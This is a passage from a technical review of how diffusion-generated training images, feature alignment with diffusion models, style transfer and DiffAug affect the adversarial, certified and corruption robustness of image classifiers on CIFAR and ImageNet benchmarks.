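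Returns diminish quickly after 500,000 images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the length of training also matters. A 400-epoch run draws only 14 million generated images in total, so it cannot use most of a pool of 50 million. With a pool of 20 million, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised accuracy under attack at the last epoch from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered accuracy even at the best epoch, from 54.57% to 53.13%. Much of the value of a very large pool therefore comes from making long training worthwhile.

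Generated images do more than prevent the late decline. Early stopping, at the epoch with the best accuracy on validation images, also prevents it, but a million generated images added about nine points over that stronger baseline.

### The CIFAR-10 record from 2021 to 2023

Researchers compare adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or an optimization loop when they classify an image, because attacks adapted to such defences often break them. The table covers only WRN-70-16, a network with 267 million weights. No classifier or generator in the table used outside data.

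| Study | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

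Before 2021, the only way to gain this much was to add more photographs. The same network reached 65.87% with extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive images. Gowal and colleagues slightly exceeded that figure with a generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. This took 100 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, and a run with a million images and 400 epochs fell about two points short. Generated images could therefore substitute for extra photographs in this task, but only in larger numbers.

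Smaller networks also improved. A ResNet-18 rose from 50.64% without generated images to 58.50% with 100 million, above the previous record for the much larger WRN-70-16.

The 2023 improvement came mostly from a better generator, which was also conditioned on class, making the labels more reliable. With one million images and 400 epochs, training on EDM images gave robust accuracy about two points higher than training on DDPM images. The larger gain, to 70.69%, also required 50 million images and five times as many epochs.

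Both studies found gains on other small-image datasets. On CIFAR-100, DDPM images raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy from 30.03% to 33.49%, and Wang and colleagues later reached 42.67% with 50 million EDM images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DDPM images raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 56.83% to 60.90%.

Results on ImageNet were much less encouraging in 2021. When Gowal and colleagues added 5 million generated images, accuracy under attacks of size 4/255 rose from 44.44% to 45.30% for ResNet-152 and from 42.57% to 42.75% for ResNet-50, which they do not regard as a significant improvement. The ResNet-152 gain was 2.27 points after 100 epochs but only 0.86 after 200, so part of the early advantage came from faster learning. ImageNet also has about 25 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10, so there is less need for extra images.

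### Why even very poor images can help

In one experiment, Gowal and colleagues generated images without a neural generator. They compressed each of the 5,000 photographs in every CIFAR-10 class to 200 numbers, then computed the average and covariance of those numbers for each class. They drew 100,000 random points per class from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that average and covariance, and converted the points back into pictures. The pictures are coloured blurs in which a person could hardly recognize anything.

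Mixing these blurs with real photographs raised a WRN-28-10's accuracy under attack by 0.93 points. Ten baseline runs averaged 54.44% with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, less than half the gain. Every mixture with 50% to 90% real images gave some improvement, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of mixture. Accuracy was highest with 80% real images and dropped once the blurs made up more than half of each batch.

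The same study compared the Gaussian images with those of four proper generators, again using a million images and a WRN-28-10. For each of 10,000 images from each source, it also found the most similar picture among equal numbers of training photographs, test photographs and other images from the same source. With a perfect generator, that picture would come from each group about a third of the time.

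| Source of the images | FID | Nearest neighbour is another generated image | Accuracy under attack (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN (GAN) | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 (GAN) | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (diffusion model) | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

DDPM images helped the most even though StyleGAN2 had a better FID. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorized its training photographs, since its images were closest to a training photograph a little more often than to a test photograph. The difference is only about 90 images in 10,000, which could easily be chance. The same comparison better explains why traditional augmentation did so little for adversarial training. About 90% of the images made by blending pairs of training photographs were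 closest to a training photograph. The blends were varied but stayed close to what the classifier had already seen.

#### The sufficient conditions

Gowal and colleagues also worked out two sets of sufficient conditions under which training on generated images alone could be as good as training on the true distribution of images.

The first set of conditions applies to a network of limited capacity. The classifier that labels the generated images must be right on every realistic image, and the generated images must follow exactly the same distribution as real ones. Generated images would then be as good as new photographs with correct labels, so this result is nearly obvious.

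The second set applies to a network with unlimited capacity and computing time. The labelling classifier must again be right on every realistic image, but the generator no longer has to be perfect. It needs only to meet two weaker conditions:

- It must never produce an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation limit of a realistic one but receives a different label. Such an image would teach the classifier the wrong answer for part of the region it is supposed to protect.
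- It must have some chance, however small, of producing every kind of realistic image.

A network with unlimited capacity can learn both the blurs and the realistic images, so it does not matter how rare the realistic ones are. A real network has to use some of its limited capacity on the blurs, so better generators should still help.

One experiment tested this difference by using BigGAN images in place of real ones. The training set was 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images, and the test set was new BigGAN images. When the BigGAN images in the training set covered all ten classes, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more accurate under attack than the ResNet-18. A larger network can therefore make better use of a few good images among many poor ones.

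The labels do not have to be perfect either. The WRN-70-16 still reached 59.83% accuracy under attack when the labelling classifier had a clean accuracy of 74.47%, compared with 63.58% when the labelling classifier was 95.68% accurate.

The conditions do not fully explain the gain from the Gaussian images. Those images vary in only 200 directions, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so they cannot reproduce the fine detail of most photographs. They therefore fail the last condition if it is applied strictly. In addition, no actual network has unlimited capacity.

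### Image quality, labels and other settings

Wang and colleagues varied image quality more finely by changing the number of denoising steps in EDM. They used both a class-conditional and an unconditional generator, and trained a WRN-28-10 on a million images each time.

| Denoising steps | FID, class as input | Accuracy under attack | FID, no class input | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
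| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.477 | 62.81% | 2.637 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.824 | 63.35% | 1.963 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.883 | 63.03% | 2.011 | 62.24% |

They conclude that a lower FID leads to higher accuracy, both clean and under attack. This holds within each type of generator, with the largest improvement between 5 and 10 steps, but not across the two types. Class-conditional images made in 10 steps had a worse FID (2.477) than unconditional images made in 20 steps (1.963), but training on them gave slightly higher accuracy under attack. A plausible reason is that the class-conditional images have more reliable labels, which FID does not measure. Small differences in FID are therefore a weak guide to which images will train the more robust classifier.

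Traditional augmentation beyond crops and flips added nothing once generated images were available. With a million generated images, crops and flips gave 63.35%, while five more elaborate methods gave between 62.81% and 63.30%. In Kua and Song's results for clean accuracy, by contrast, traditional augmentation achieved a large part of the gain. Their classifiers did not face an attacker, and Wang and colleagues tested augmentation on top of generated images, not as an alternative.

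Small differences between recipes should be interpreted cautiously. Wang and colleagues report 64.05% in one table and 65.21% in another for what appears to be the same network, image pool and batch size. This difference is about ten times the spread they measured across repeated runs, so some unreported setting probably differed.

### Using the diffusion model's internal features

Work after 2023 mostly kept the same method and scaled it up or added to it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied scaling laws, formulas that relate performance to the resources used in training, and also ran an evaluation with people. According to Huang and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues followed the set-up of Wang and colleagues and attributed much of the benefit of generated data to better image quality.

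Huang and colleagues asked whether a diffusion model can help make classifiers robust in ways other than supplying images. To remove noise, the model must form an internal description of what an image contains. A simple classifier built on these internal features withstands small perturbations better than an ordinarily trained network, though it is far less robust than an adversarially trained one. The features also depend less on fine, high-frequency detail, which attacks often exploit.

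Their method, diffusion representation alignment, adds a second goal to adversarial training:

1. Add a little noise to the clean image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model, and record the features from a middle layer.
2. Pass the attacked version of the image through the classifier and record the classifier's own features.
3. Convert the classifier's features to the diffusion model's format with a small extra network.
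4. Reward the classifier when the two sets of features point in a similar direction.

The total loss is the usual adversarial loss minus 1.2 times the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which is 1 when they point the same way. The diffusion model and the extra network are used only during training, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model is the same EDM that made the generated images, so the method adds no outside data.

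Each cell below gives the result without alignment, then with it. The ℓ2 column gives results for an attack that the classifiers did not train against, with a limit of 0.5.

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 | 62.28 → 66.10 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.12 → 92.32 | 63.35 → 64.09 | 66.70 → 69.19 |
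| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 | 70.25 → 71.77 |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 92.21 → 93.26 | 66.41 → 67.68 | 70.08 → 72.52 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 | 72.00 → 73.68 |

Generated images help far more than alignment against the ℓ∞ attack. A million of them add about eight points, and alignment then adds less than one. Alignment also adds less with generated images than without them, which suggests that the two methods partly supply the same information. Alignment lengthens CIFAR training by only about 4%, and 400 epochs with it gave a slightly better result than 800 epochs without it (64.09% against 63.96%).

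The highest figure, 72.03%, is above the results of the other methods in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. That comparison leaves out the models from Bartoldson and colleagues, so it does not show that 72.03% is a record.

Two controls suggest that the features are useful because they come from learning to generate images. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images and used its features as the alignment target, accuracy under attack was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without alignment. On ImageNet, features from three general-purpose image models (DINOv3, MAE and CLIP) made training collapse within a few epochs. Features from Stable Diffusion, which was not trained specifically on CIFAR-10, raised accuracy on that dataset only to 63.60%, less than features from the smaller model trained on CIFAR-10.

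#### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues generated 4 million images with LightningDiT, a recent diffusion model. They trained both classifiers for 100 epochs, starting from the pretrained model DINOv3, so the classifiers had already learned from photographs outside ImageNet.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ2 attack, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, real images only | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
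| ConvNeXt-B, with generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ConvNeXt-B, with generated images and alignment | 76.30% | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| ViT-B/16, real images only | 73.75% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16, with generated images | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |
| ViT-B/16, with generated images and alignment | 76.86% | 55.53% | 55.81% |

Generated images added 4.94 and 3.26 points under the ℓ∞ attack, several times the gain from 2021. The generator and both networks are newer, so it is unclear which change made the gain larger. Since the 2021 gain shrank between 100 and 200 epochs, part of the newer gain might also disappear with longer training.

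#### What changes inside the classifier

Huang and colleagues also used principal component analysis to examine how the classifiers store what they have learned. This method finds the directions in which a classifier's features vary most. The researchers kept only the leading directions and measured how many the classifier needed to retain 99% of its clean accuracy and how many gave the highest accuracy under attack.

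| Training on CIFAR-10 (WRN-28-10) | Directions for 99% of clean accuracy | Directions for best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 14 | 9 |
| Real images and alignment | 42 | 22 |
| Real and generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Real and generated images, and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Generated images concentrated the useful information in slightly fewer directions, while alignment spread it across more. As the researchers restored more directions, accuracy under attack rose and then fell, which suggests that attacks particularly exploit the minor directions.

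A second test used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a classifier's features from a small number of active components. They rebuilt the features more accurately for classifiers trained with generated images, and more accurately still when alignment was added. The features were therefore easier to separate into simple parts. Both tests compare finished classifiers, so they do not show that these changes cause the robustness. The drop from 14 directions to 11 is also small.

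### Which generated images help most

Earlier work had found that diffusion images are easier to classify than real photographs, which may explain the more concentrated features. Huang and colleagues therefore suspect that realism may not be the main reason generated images help. If so, researchers could optimize generators for how useful their images are in training instead of how real they look.

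Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, took up this idea because generation is slow. They estimated that generating 100 million DDPM images takes more than 99 GPU-days, and looked for a way to get more benefit from each image.

Their theory, like Zheng and colleagues' simulation, uses two clouds of points and a classifier that averages the labelled points to find the direction separating the classes. The classifier first learns a rough direction from the real points, uses it to label the generated points, and then averages over both. In this model, the classifier becomes more accurate under attack when the generated classes are easier to tell apart, because well-separated points receive fewer wrong labels and their average gives the direction more precisely.

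In their practical method, Ouyang and colleagues change how the diffusion model samples by adding the gradient of a contrastive loss at each denoising step. This loss compares an image's closeness to a chosen partner with its closeness to other images. A weight λ sets the strength of the guidance, which is meant to make the images in a batch easier to tell apart. The researchers can choose the partners and the contrasting images in several ways. They report good results in simulations and on image datasets.

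The theory applies only partly to real photographs. With two round clouds, the classifier only has to learn the direction between their centres. A classifier for cats and dogs also has to handle pictures close to the boundary between the classes, and a set of images chosen for being easy to tell apart may include few of those. By contrast, Wang and colleagues attribute part of EDM's benefit to generated images that are hard to classify robustly.

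### Certified robustness

Certified classifiers rely on a proof of robustness rather than on testing with attacks. The designs considered here limit how fast the network's outputs can change as its input changes. For example, if a perturbation of size ε can move each class score by at most ε, a class that leads by more than 2ε keeps the highest score. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and has such a proof for.

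*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* tested whether generated images also improve certified robustness. The researchers trained four network designs on 30% real and 70% generated images from the EDM pool, and all four improved on CIFAR-10. The table compares each design's best certified accuracy with and without generated images, though the two runs sometimes used different settings.

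| Design | Attack limit | Best without generated images | Best with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% |

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* reports its largest CIFAR-10 gain, 5.28 points (from 36.50% to 41.78%), for a SortNet trained without dropout. Dropout reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network. Dropout alone raised the baseline to 39.72%, so the gain over the best SortNet trained only on real images was 2.06 points. The gain over the best previously published result was 1.39 points. On CIFAR-100, SortNet gained 8.08 points, from 9.20% to 17.28%, but the paper gives no baseline with dropout there. The other three designs gained between 1.11 and 3.64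 points.

Generated images helped most when the baseline had a large generalization gap, measured as the difference between clean accuracy on training images and on test images. Removing dropout from SortNet widened this gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points, and the largest gain from generated images at the same training length rose from 1.60 to 4.27 points. The gain increased with the gap at a similar rate across the four designs, but the starting level differed. A researcher could therefore use the gap to predict which version of a design will benefit more, but not the exact gain for a new design.

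This fits the idea that generated images reduce overfitting, and not only robust overfitting. Even without generated images, the certified classifiers lost less than half a point between their best and last epochs, yet adding the images still improved them. Pools of 1, 5 and 10 million images gave similar results. Longer training had a more consistent effect than pool size, as it did for adversarial training.

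Certified accuracy was much lower than accuracy measured under attack. At the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 41.78%, while the best adversarially trained classifier from Wang and colleagues kept 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. A stronger attack could lower the AutoAttack figure, but the certified figure is proven to hold for every attack within that limit.

### Other attacks and the cost of training

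Robustness gained against one kind of attack carries over only partly to another. Wang and colleagues trained the WRN-70-16 on 50 million generated images twice, once against ℓ2 attacks and once against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2-trained version reached 84.86% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 (almost exactly 0.5). Huang and colleagues report that the ℓ∞-trained version reached only 69.78% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

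More generated data does not always improve accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. Moving from a WRN-28-10 with 20 million images to a WRN-70-16 with 50 million raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 67.31% to 70.69% but lowered it under the ℓ2 attack from 70.25% to 69.78%. On ImageNet, generated images raised the ViT-B/16's accuracy by 3.26 points under the ℓ∞ attack and lowered it by 2.51 points under the ℓ2 attack, a loss that alignment more than reversed. The ConvNeXt-B gained under both attacks.

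Training also takes a lot of computation for such small pictures. Huang and colleagues needed about two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four H100 graphics processors, so a run of 2,000 epochs takes nearly three days. Their whole project used about 6,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computation used to generate the 50 million CIFAR-10 images, which Wang and colleagues had already released.

All these classifiers also trained on attacked or certified versions of their images. Adding generated images to ordinary training is different because the loss has no term that penalizes a classifier for changing its prediction under a small perturbation. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way on generated images alone have shown weak adversarial robustness.

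## Experiments on blurred, noisy and corrupted images

Siedel and colleagues note that the top classifiers for adversarial robustness on RobustBench all use generated images, while the top classifiers for corruption robustness use only traditional augmentation. Their experiments, published in December 2025, test whether generated images can also improve corruption robustness.

Noise, blur and fog, unlike adversarial attacks, do not depend on the classifier, so ordinary training on varied images can prepare it for them. The question is whether generated images add useful variety beyond traditional augmentation.

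### Combining generated images with style transfer

Siedel and colleagues vary the training images in three ways.

1. A share λ of each batch comes from the million generated images that Wang and colleagues had released, and the size of an epoch stays the same.
2. Style transfer repaints some of the images, real and generated, with the colours and textures of a painting. The styles come from 1,000 paintings.
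3. TrivialAugment, a traditional augmentation method, picks a random edit from a fixed list, such as a rotation or a contrast change, and applies it at a random strength.

The style transfer step uses a network trained on ImageNet to turn each picture into feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place. If c is a feature map of the training image and s is the matching map of the painting, the method computes

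AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) × (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s),

where μ is the average over the grid and σ is the standard deviation. The training image's map takes on the painting's average and spread, but its high and low points stay where they were. This mostly preserves the outline of a frog while changing its skin. A second network then converts the maps back into a picture.

The method can also weaken the style by blending the old and new maps. Full strength worked best on real photographs. On generated images, stronger styles improved robustness to corruption but eventually lowered accuracy on clean images, so the researchers chose a random strength for each image.

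Style transfer uses outside data, because its network was trained on ImageNet and the paintings are extra images. The full pipeline therefore uses outside data, even though the CIFAR generators used none.

### What each part contributes

The main experiments used a WRN-28-4, a smaller wide residual network than those used in adversarial training, trained for 300 epochs. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 15 standard corruptions. Training for every row also included crops and flips.

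| Training images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 71.55% | 48.11% | 24.67% |
| Real and generated images | 72.76% | 51.09% | 33.43% |
| Real images, TrivialAugment | 87.10% | 64.99% | 39.64% |
| Real images, TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 91.71% | 71.16% | 40.33% |
| Real and generated images, style transfer, TrivialAugment | 91.35% | 71.14% | 49.26% |

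Generated images alone helped much less than TrivialAugment on all three test sets. On CIFAR-10-C they added 1.21 points, against 15.55 for TrivialAugment.

The generated images also raised clean accuracy by about as much as corrupted accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 94.61% to 95.81%, but corruption still lowered accuracy by about 23 points, as it had before the images were added. The drop stayed at about 29 points on CIFAR-100 and grew from 37 to 40 on TinyImageNet. The classifiers became more accurate overall but no less sensitive to corruption. TrivialAugment, by contrast, reduced the drop on CIFAR-10 to less than 10 points.

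The most important comparison for the full combination is the fourth row of the table, which adds two more traditional methods, one that blanks out random patches and one that adds types of noise not found in the test sets. This traditional mixture uses no generator or style transfer, but it matched the full combination on both CIFAR sets. It also matched it on a second group of test sets, whose corruptions differ more from one another and from the standard 15. On that group, the traditional mixture scored 86.13% on CIFAR-10 and 61.25% on CIFAR-100, and the full combination scored 86.10% and 61.61%.

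On TinyImageNet-C, the full combination led by almost nine points. However, the generated images for TinyImageNet came from a generator trained on all of ImageNet, so this gain, the largest, includes the benefit of outside data. In adversarial training, Wang and colleagues had found a much smaller gain on this dataset when the generator was trained on TinyImageNet alone.

Another experiment isolates the effect of the generated images. Each cell gives accuracy without them, then with them, averaged over all the corruptions in the test set rather than only the standard 15.

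| Other augmentation | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.84 → 51.96 | 24.61 → 33.74 |
| Style transfer | 62.27 → 63.69 | 34.82 → 39.23 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87 → 67.10 | 39.40 → 45.57 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.10 → 71.56 | 44.41 → 48.00 |

The generated images helped in every comparison, but they helped less with strong augmentation. On CIFAR-100-C the gain fell from 3.12 points to less than 1.5, and on TinyImageNet-C it fell from 9.13 points to 3.59 with both methods. The best share of generated images also fell as augmentation became stronger, although it was higher with style transfer than with other methods.

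These tables give the best of three runs and no measure of spread. The full combination scores 48.00% on TinyImageNet-C here but 48.76% in another table, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

#### Other networks and longer training

The advantage on TinyImageNet-C also appeared with other networks. Compared with the traditional mixture, the full combination raised accuracy from 38.14% to 50.54% for a DenseNet and from 34.40% to 47.33% for a ResNeXt, both convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100-C, their accuracy rose by only 0.55 and 1.53 points, respectively.

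A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet improved from 57.68% to 61.99% on TinyImageNet-C. The classifier had probably already seen the photographs used to train the generator, so the gain is less likely to come from outside data. Style transfer may still account for much of the gain, because no run used only style transfer and TrivialAugment.

For each dataset, Siedel and colleagues also trained their best combination for 600 epochs and compared it with NoisyMix, the leading method for corruption robustness on the CIFAR datasets.

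| Method, 600 epochs | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyMix | 92.80% | 72.78% | 41.31% |
| Best combination with generated images | 93.54% | 74.90% | 50.15% |

The abstract gives the last figure as 50.86%. For the CIFAR sets, the best combination also included random erasing and noise. It beat NoisyMix by 0.74 and 2.12 points, but part of that lead must come from the other components.

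### Why stylized images help

Siedel and colleagues suggest that generated images have good shapes but slightly unrealistic textures. Style transfer replaces those textures with arbitrary ones, so the classifier has to learn the shapes. In their tuning experiments on the CIFAR datasets, the best results came from stylizing a larger proportion of generated images than of real ones, which fits this explanation.

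Their results with and without generated images support it less clearly. If style transfer mainly repaired flaws in generated images, it should help more with those images than without them. With TrivialAugment, style transfer added 4.23 points on CIFAR-100-C without generated images and 4.46 with them. On TinyImageNet-C, it added 5.01 points without them and only 2.43 with them. Style transfer also works well on real photographs, which have no unrealistic textures to repair.

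There is also evidence that learning shapes is not what protects a classifier from corruptions. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes with several kinds of altered pictures, including edge maps, which keep an object's outline and remove its texture. They then tested the networks on 400 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The network trained on ordinary photographs classified 63 of them by shape, the one trained with stylized images 144, and the one trained with edge maps 155.

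Edge maps produced the strongest preference for shape, but only the stylized images considerably improved corruption robustness. Stylizing the edge maps strengthened the preference further. The highest robustness came only when the researchers blended the original photographs back in, which greatly weakened the preference. They conclude that style transfer works as a strong form of augmentation and that the preference for shape is a by-product. This is also a simpler explanation for the new results, because it applies equally to real and generated images.

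### Does FID predict which images will help?

Style transfer makes FID much worse. For the generated CIFAR-10 images, Siedel and colleagues measured an FID of 2.52 when none were stylized, 18.05 when half were and 52.03 when all were. This is almost inevitable, because style transfer is designed to change the kind of feature statistics that FID compares.

Stylizing some of the generated images improved training even though it raised their FID. On CIFAR-100, with 70% generated data, clean accuracy was highest when 40% of the generated images were stylized, and corruption robustness was highest at 50%. FID was 3.32 for the unaltered images, 9.55 with 40% stylized and 13.06 with 50% stylized.

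Siedel and colleagues present this as evidence against Wang and colleagues' claim that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy. Both results can be true, because generator errors and deliberate variation both raise FID. Wang and colleagues changed the number of denoising steps, so a higher FID meant more generator errors, and they tested accuracy under attack. In Siedel and colleagues' experiment, the higher FID came from useful variation added after generation, and they tested accuracy on corrupted images.

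FID may therefore still help compare generators before augmentation, but it is a poor measure of how useful the final training images are. Siedel and colleagues suggest measuring coverage instead, which is how much of the variety in real images the generated ones reproduce.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Ravuri and Vinyals scored generators by training a classifier only on their images and testing it on real ones. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), this test revealed large deficits that FID had not shown.

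In satellite-image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) found that adding GAN images to the real training set worsened its FID from 2.1 to 21.3 but raised the segmentation score from 76.5 to 77.6. The FID of 2.1 compares real images with other real images, so it would be low however useful the GAN images were. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025) found the opposite pattern for retinal images: sets with a lower FID improved segmentation more and kept helping as they grew. Neither study measured corruption robustness.

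### Where the combination fails

Some methods that work well alone reduce accuracy when added to this pipeline. Mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images, raised a plain classifier's accuracy from 71.55% to 74.61% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.11% to 53.04% on CIFAR-100-C. When Siedel and colleagues added them to the full combination, accuracy fell by 0.54 points on CIFAR-10-C, 2.49 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.68 on TinyImageNet-C. Clean accuracy also fell on all three datasets. These drops occurred even though real images were combined only with real ones and generated images only with generated ones.

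A consistency loss, which rewards a classifier for giving similar answers to different versions of an image, also helped little. It added 0.23 points on CIFAR-10-C but lowered the TinyImageNet-C score by 2.94, despite tripling the number of images per step. Random erasing and noise were more compatible, adding 1.03 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.23 on CIFAR-100-C, but they lowered the TinyImageNet-C score by 0.76.

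Style transfer is also slow. An epoch on CIFAR-100 took 48 seconds with style transfer and TrivialAugment, 38 seconds with NoisyMix, and 18 seconds with the baseline.

#### How the generator affects validation results

Siedel and colleagues chose the pipeline's many settings using 20% of the training photographs. The CIFAR generators had already been trained on those photographs, so the generated images leaked information about them to the classifier.

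A larger share of generated images causes more leakage, so validation accuracy can keep rising after the real benefit has stopped growing. The chosen shares, about 50% for the CIFAR sets and 60% for TinyImageNet, are therefore probably too high. The bias affects the choice of settings more than the final comparison, because the test photographs were separate. If anything, a better-chosen share might have given slightly higher test scores.

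They also tried population-based training, which runs many copies of a classifier at once and keeps adjusting the settings of the best ones. The share of generated images gradually fell from 50% during training. The classifiers scored 91.94% on CIFAR-10-C, 71.55% on CIFAR-100-C and 47.78% on TinyImageNet-C. Compared with the results from fixed settings, these scores are close on the first two datasets and somewhat lower on the third. The search used the same validation photographs, so it does not remove the bias.

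### DiffAug: noising and denoising in one step

*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) uses a diffusion model to edit photographs during training without producing finished images. It edits each photograph x₀ as follows.

1. Choose a random step t between 0 and the last step T.
2. Add the corresponding amount of noise, which gives x_t = a_t x₀ + b_t n.
3. Ask the diffusion model once to predict the noise, and subtract its prediction n̂:

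   x̂ = x_t − b_t n̂.
4. Train the classifier on x̂ with the original label, alongside the normally augmented photograph.

The result x̂ is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. With little noise, only images close to the original are likely, so x̂ looks almost unchanged. With a lot of noise, very different images become possible, and their average is a blur. Some heavily noised images of a dog came out looking like buildings.

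Some of these pictures are mislabelled, but labels are less reliable on blurrier images, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about them. Sastry and colleagues avoided longer denoising because it could turn the picture of the dog into a sharp picture of a building, still labelled "dog", with no blur to indicate that the label is unreliable.

#### Results on corrupted images

The main experiments used ImageNet and a diffusion model trained without outside data. The table lists accuracy with and without DiffAug at the strongest level of corruption in ImageNet-C. AugMix blends several altered copies of a photograph, and DeepAugment distorts photographs inside an image-processing network.

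| Classifier and other augmentation | ImageNet-C, strongest level | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.87 → 20.87 | 76.15 → 75.95 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 26.72 → 29.47 | 77.53 → 77.34 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 31.93 → 33.78 | 76.65 → 76.51 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix and DeepAugment | 39.52 → 41.24 | 75.81 → 75.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.75 → 52.78 | 83.71 → 83.59 |

Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points while accuracy on clean images fell slightly, so these classifiers became less sensitive to corruption. The ordinary generated images in the CIFAR experiments did not achieve this by themselves. The effect is still modest, since AugMix alone added almost nine points to the plain ResNet-50, about three times as much as DiffAug.

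The improvement varied by corruption, averaging 4.9 points for blur, 2.5 for noise, 1.0 for weather effects and 0.8 for digital effects such as compression. For the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment, accuracy on heavily compressed images fell from 37.48% to 34.33%. The large gain on blur makes sense because many DiffAug images are blurry.

Sastry and colleagues checked whether longer training could explain the gain. Ten more epochs with AugMix alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 26.72% to 27.14%, while ten that included DiffAug raised it to 29.47%. They also trained separate classifiers on the less noised and more noised halves of the range. The classifier trained on less noised images reached 26.93%, and the one trained on more noised images reached 30.29%, which was better than using the full range. The images that looked least like the original photographs helped most against corruption,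 which is further evidence that realism is a poor measure of usefulness here.

The same edit can also help at test time, when the classifier averages its predictions over several noised and denoised versions of each image. Combined with DiffAug training, this raised the plain ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 32.22%, but it took about half a second per image. It did not help the DiffAug-trained vision transformer, whose accuracy fell from 52.78% to 51.87%.

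#### Certified accuracy and unfamiliar images

Sastry and colleagues also measured certified accuracy using denoised smoothing. This defence makes thousands of noisy copies of a test image, denoises each in one step and takes the classifier's most common answer. If one class wins by a large enough margin, there is a statistical guarantee that no ℓ2 perturbation below a certain size would change the answer.

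On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, DiffAug improved the vision transformer's certified accuracy at all six perturbation sizes, by 2.9 to 7.0 percentage points. The highest accuracy rose from 36.3% to 40.3% and the lowest from 8.1% to 11.0%. In the defence used for this test, the classifier receives one-step denoised images like those it was trained on, so the gain may not carry over to other defences.

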